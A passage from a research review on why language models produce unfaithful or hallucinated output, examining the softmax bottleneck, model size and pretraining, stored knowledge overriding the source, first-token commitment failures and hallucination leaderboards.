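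Chance in training does not explain most of the gap between the larger models and the counts. Izzo compared Pythia models trained with different starting values and data orders. The larger ones differed less from each other than from the counts, so they shared most of their error, which could still come from the design or the training method. The two largest Pythia models were also initialized with the wrong parameters, and all the Pythia models are much smaller than today's leading models.

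### Learning through a narrow output layer

In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) argue that the output layer's main harm is to learning. After each prediction, training calculates how the score of every word in the vocabulary should change. These corrections, called gradients, must pass back through the output layer to reach the rest of the network. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a hidden state of 4,000 numbers, the layer compresses 50,000 corrections into 4,000 numbers.

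In models from five families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, Godey and Artzi found that 95% to 99% of the gradient's norm, or length, lies in directions that the output layer removes. The surviving part had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 with the full gradient, so it is roughly 10% to 30% as long. These percentages can add up to more than 100% because the removed and surviving parts are at right angles. While the word vectors stay fixed, no change in the hidden state could move the scores in the removed directions, so the loss of gradient is closely tied to the limit on rank.

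Their best evidence for a separate learning problem is an artificial language in which every sequence repeats one symbol. They prove that a hidden state of two numbers can give the most likely next word its correct probability, to any precision. A transformer can therefore represent this language almost perfectly. They trained one with a width of 576 on 41 million tokens, using vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Learning became harder as the vocabulary grew, and with the largest one, no learning rate they tried worked properly. In a sample from that model, most of the symbols were not the one it was supposed to repeat.

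The task resembles the simplest form of faithful copying, and the model fails at it even though it could represent the solution. But the experiment does not establish that lost gradients are the reason. The amount of text stayed the same, so each symbol appeared about 40,000 times with the smallest vocabulary and only about 300 times with the largest. Godey and Artzi consider 300 examples plenty for such a simple rule. A control with equal numbers of examples per symbol would test whether they are right.

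They also trained eight language models with the same network of width 4,096, but passed the output through a stage of 32 to 4,096 numbers. The model with the widest stage needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the model with the narrowest stage reached after 11 billion, so it learned about 16 times faster. Even widening the stage from 2,048 to 4,096 raised the average score on later tests by 0.55 points. But a narrower stage limits both what the model can represent and how it learns, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects. A mathematical guarantee about the most likely word does not separate them either, because the training loss depends on the whole distribution.

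### Representation or optimization?

The proof that two numbers are enough is compatible with the parallelogram example because the two make different assumptions. Godey and Artzi choose the word vectors freely and consider only the most likely word. Chang and McCallum start from the vectors that training tends to produce and require two words to be likely at once. Given those vectors, the model cannot represent some distributions. But the vectors are parameters, so the model might avoid the problem at the same width if training produced different vectors, and the apparent limit of representation would then be partly a result of optimization.

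The evidence suggests that the rank of the output layer is not the main reason models of Pythia's size fail to match the distribution of their data. Izzo's table fits much better at the same rank, and the artificial language shows that a model can fail to learn what it can represent. Neither result identifies the actual cause, which could lie in the gradients, the earlier layers or the amount of data. Godey and Artzi tried several ways to reduce the loss of gradient without redesigning the output layer, but all of them slowed learning, so no experiment has yet shown that fixing the gradients helps.

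A better test would be to train a model with a wide output layer, compress that layer to a lower rank, and compare the resulting model with one trained at the lower rank from the start. If the compressed model did much better, the narrow layer must have hindered learning, since both models could represent the same distributions. If both did equally badly, the limit on rank would be the more likely explanation.

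The link to unfaithful text is even weaker. Neither Izzo nor Godey and Artzi measured whether output agreed with a source. Only the pointer-network experiments measured anything close to faithfulness. They found small gains on an automatic score, and more copying might explain those gains. The softmax bottleneck can cause a model to write "queen" where the source has "king" and "woman", but it is unknown what share of the errors in real summaries it causes.

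## Model size, pretraining and stored knowledge

A larger model with more pretraining should process its source text more accurately, but it also has more stored knowledge that it can add to its output or use in place of the source. Increasing model size and pretraining could therefore either improve or reduce faithfulness.

### One network, two starting points

Comparing TranS2S and BertS2S, two of the summarizers that Maynez and colleagues tested on XSum, comes close to isolating the effect of pretraining. Both are 12-layer Transformers with 768-dimensional hidden states that were trained on the same articles by maximum likelihood and generate summaries by beam search with four candidates. TranS2S started from random parameters, while BertS2S started from those of BERT, a pretrained network, except for randomly initialized parameters connecting the decoder to the article.

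The table gives percentages of 500 summaries. Some summaries contain both kinds of error.

| Model | Misrepresents the article | Adds outside material | Unfaithful overall | Unfaithful but true | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 4.6% | 25.3% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 7.8% | 34.7% |

Maynez and colleagues conclude that pretraining improves faithfulness, but their significance tests only weakly support this, because BertS2S and TranS2S did not differ significantly in either kind of error. The difference in the last column is larger and appears to be significant. About a third of it comes from unfaithful summaries that happened to be true, which made up 11% of BertS2S's unfaithful summaries and 6% of TranS2S's.

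Extra capacity is unlikely to explain the improvement. BertS2S uses the same parameters to read the article and write the summary, so it should have fewer parameters than TranS2S. But this sharing is a second difference between the models, and the comparison also can't show whether BERT contributed facts or just a better grasp of English.

Pretraining does not always help either. A third model had the same depth and width but started from GPT, another pretrained network. Its ROUGE-1 score was 21.8, compared with 32.3 for TranS2S, and the researchers left it out of the human ratings.

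### Smaller and larger summarizers

In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) prompted four released models to summarize news articles and the conversations in SAMSum. GPT-4o then marked every span inconsistent with the source. The middle columns of the table show the share of summaries with at least one marked span.

The researchers next fine-tuned all four models on the same summaries in which GPT-4o had found no errors. The last two columns give GPT-4o's average rating, out of 5, for the new SAMSum summaries' consistency with the source. "Unlikelihood" training also uses the faulty summaries and adds a loss of −ln(1 − p) for each marked word, where p is the probability the model gives that word.

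| Model | CNN/DM | SAMSum | XSum | Rating, ordinary fine-tuning | Rating, unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64% | 83% | 70% | 4.04 | 4.17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 55% | 52% | 56% | 4.17 | 4.34 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22% | 30% | 39% | 4.53 | 4.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 30% | 25% | 4.58 | 4.75 |

The two larger models were unfaithful less often on every dataset, and their errors were shorter. In Llama 1B's unfaithful summaries of conversations, 43% of the words were in marked spans, compared with 23% for Llama 8B.

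The ratings after fine-tuning are more informative because by then all four models had learned from the same clean summaries. The two Llama models were still 0.55 points apart. Unlikelihood training raised the rating of each by less than 0.2 points, so in this experiment the choice of model mattered more than the choice of loss.

The comparison does not show that size was the reason. The Llamas come from different releases and may differ in training data and training method. Models of similar size also differed considerably. SmolLM2's rate on SAMSum was 31 points below Llama 1B's, and OLMo's rate on XSum was 15 points above Llama 8B's. The table includes 7,565 CNN/DM summaries by Llama 1B but 14,857 by Llama 8B, so the models may not have summarized the same articles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish how reliable GPT-4o's labels are.

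### Size when the training data is fully known

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, varied model size in a much better controlled experiment. They trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch on a knowledge graph, a database of facts that each consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and a song title. In the test, a model received a subject and a relation and had to supply the object. An answer counted as a hallucination if it did not match any object that the training data gave for that pair.

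The data defined which answers were correct, so noisy references could not make an answer wrong. Each fact also appeared only once per pass through the data, whereas ordinary text repeats many facts in different words.

For a fixed set of facts, larger models and longer training generally reduced errors. With about 6.5 million facts, the largest model still got about 5% of the questions wrong after its longest training, even though it had seen every answer. Always choosing the most probable answer reduced this to about 1.5%. With ten times as many facts but the same model size and number of passes, the error rate rose. A capacity limit would have this effect, because the model has to store more in the same number of parameters.

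The amount of training mattered as well as model size. Models needed 20 or more passes over the training data to approach their lowest error rate, while developers usually train language models for one pass or a few. Reducing errors to 5% on facts in the training data took a model about ten times larger than an influential earlier study recommended for that amount of data. On facts missing from the training data, every model was wrong at least half the time, and long training eventually increased these errors.

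These models had no source at test time, so Hron and colleagues measured failures of memory rather than unfaithfulness. When there is a source, as in the London example, better memory mainly makes the details a model adds more likely to be true.

Hron and colleagues also trained detectors for these errors and report that larger models' errors were harder to detect. If so, a study that relies on a detector could exaggerate the benefit of size. But their measure combines recall, the share of errors that a detector catches, with precision, the share of flagged answers that are really wrong. Precision falls when errors become rarer, even if the detector is just as good. For example, a detector that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers has a precision of 94% when half the answers are wrong, but only 46% when 5% are. The measure therefore depends on the error rate, although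 they write that it does not, and at least part of the trend may come from larger models making fewer errors.

### When stored knowledge competes with the source

A model can have the relevant facts in its prompt and still give the answer that its training made familiar. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash, because short distances usually go with walking in their training text.

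Hu and colleagues describe the choice as a competition between two associations, each weighted by how common it was in pretraining. Suppose the association between short distances and walking is 20 times as common as the one between car washes and bringing a car. If the prompt as a whole favors bringing the car by a factor of 10, walking is still favored by two to one.

Their main theorem assumes that the prompt favors neither association, in which case the more common one must determine the output. This nearly assumes the conclusion. A more general version gives the prompt limited influence, as in the example above.

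Two sets of questions tested the idea. In the first, a model read a description that fitted two similar scientists, then a fact that ruled one out, and had to choose between them. It received either only their names or full profiles of both. The second set had 500 everyday choices like the car wash, each with the deciding detail in the prompt. In one, payroll scans receipts while the toll agency requires the original receipt for a refund, and the question is what to submit to payroll. A copy is correct, but one model chose the original.

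The table gives error rates. Where there are two figures, the first is for little or no reasoning before the answer and the second is for more reasoning.

| Model | Scientists, names only | Scientists, with profiles | Everyday choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% / 6.2% | 0.2% / 0% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% / 10.3% | 0% / 0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% / 3.1% | 0% / 0% | 3.6% |
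| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% / 10.6% | 3.4% / 0% | 36.4% |

Missing knowledge does not explain most of the errors in the first column. The researchers also asked each model two separate questions about the deciding facts. With little reasoning, Claude answered both questions correctly for 76% of the items but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of its errors.

When the prompt included the profiles, the errors almost disappeared, although the models' stored associations had not changed. This is good evidence that current models can use a source for a simple comparison, but not that they can follow a source over their stored knowledge, because the profiles were accurate and did not contradict that knowledge. When a document does contradict a model's stored knowledge, as in the experiment by Zahraei and colleagues, larger models usually had larger gaps in faithfulness.

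In the everyday choices, the deciding detail conflicts with a habit, so they are closer to a test of faithfulness, and models made errors much more often on them. But Hu and colleagues wrote the scenarios to be tempting, so the error rates do not indicate how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. They also had no control set that required the same reasoning without a tempting cue, so some of the questions may just be hard.

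Models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Claude, with little reasoning, was wrong on 17% of these questions and 34% of the others. This counts against a simple version of the frequency explanation, in which models favor whatever they have read about most. Hu and colleagues suggest that more specific associations matter, such as between a person and an award, but they could not check this because they had no access to the models' pretraining data.

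### Wrong answers despite probability on the right one

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) looked at the probabilities behind wrong answers. They asked instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models 3,000 short factual questions each, without providing a source. At the first word of the answer, they added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin a correct answer.

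For a question about Saint Basil's Cathedral, one model gave a combined probability of about half to three tokens that could begin a correct answer: "Saint" (24%), "C" for "Cathedral" (13%) and "St" (12%). The decoder picks the single most probable token, so it chose "Mos" (31%), the beginning of a wrong answer.

Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the tokens that could begin a correct answer had a total probability of at least 20%. The table's percentages are shares of all wrong answers. The last column counts only commitment failures in which the first token was already wrong, as in the cathedral example.

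| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Wrong from the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 (3.3%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 (8.8%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 (10.2%) |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 (2.9%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 (6.0%) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 (6.0%) |

They conclude that larger models "misfire more often on what they know." The last column supports this much less than the one before it does. In most commitment failures, only the first token matched the correct answer, as when a model writes "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" does not show that the model had Adam Smith as a candidate. The scoring also counts a correct answer as wrong if its wording is missing from the dataset's list, which would most affect models that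 store more answers.

The evidence that the model assigned substantial probability to the right answer is stronger in the cases that were wrong from the first token. These cases became more common as models grew to 8 or 9 billion parameters but were slightly less common in the largest models. Their share of Llama's errors still rose from 8B to 70B because the other errors fell faster.

Comparing these models with their base versions, which had no instruction tuning, separates the effect of size from that of later training. When the first token was wrong, the instruction-tuned Llama models gave it an average probability of 33% at 1B and 49% at 70B, compared with 26% and 33% in the base models. The Qwen models had a similar pattern, so the growing confidence in wrong answers comes mainly from the combination of size and instruction tuning.

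A decoder that added up the probabilities of the different ways to start each answer would have chosen the cathedral. This would help less with the largest instruction-tuned models, which usually put nearly all of the correct answer's probability on one token and assign an even higher probability to a wrong token.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models often answer a question even when they represent internally that it is unanswerable. In every model tested, the components that promote answering act earlier in the network than those that promote abstaining, which often fail to reverse the outcome. A larger network may not correct this error, because the model already represents the information it needs but does not use it.

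### How often released models are unfaithful

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark from Google, tests models separately on answering from a document and from memory. The table gives its accuracy scores from December 2025, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±2 points.

| Model | From a document | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
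| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |

The best of these models failed on about a quarter of the document questions, though some failures may not have been unsupported claims. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than its predecessor when answering from memory but 5 points lower when answering from a document, so more stored knowledge does not guarantee more faithful answers. The added knowledge may not have caused the decline, since Google could have changed many other things between the two versions.

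Newer models have replaced all four, and their results depend heavily on the task. In 2026, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors on 2,925 questions about scientists when given the profiles. In the summarization study by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the models' average rate of unsupported claims was above 20% on most datasets. A hallucination rate for current models would therefore mean little without the task, the unit of counting and the date.

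Hallucination rates from the same leaderboard can be hard to compare over time, because the test can change. Vectara, which ranks language models by how often they hallucinate, introduced a new version of its leaderboard after nearly two years, saying that measurement has to evolve with the models. Rates from the two versions are not directly comparable.

Such rankings also cannot show how much size contributes, because released models of different sizes usually also differ in pretraining data, later training, answer length and readiness to abstain. Any of these can change the rate of unfaithful output, and the developers of many commercial models do not publish their size. Reasoning alone can change the rate substantially while the parameters stay fixed, as it did for Claude on the scientist questions.

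The Pythia models, which Izzo compared with their training data, would allow a more controlled comparison. Researchers could fine-tune every size on the same clean references, use the same decoder, and have people rate outputs of similar length. To separate better use of the source from greater stored knowledge, they could include some sources about invented people and others that contradict well-known facts. A larger model would have no stored facts about the invented people to help or mislead it, so any improvement on those sources would have to come from how it used them.
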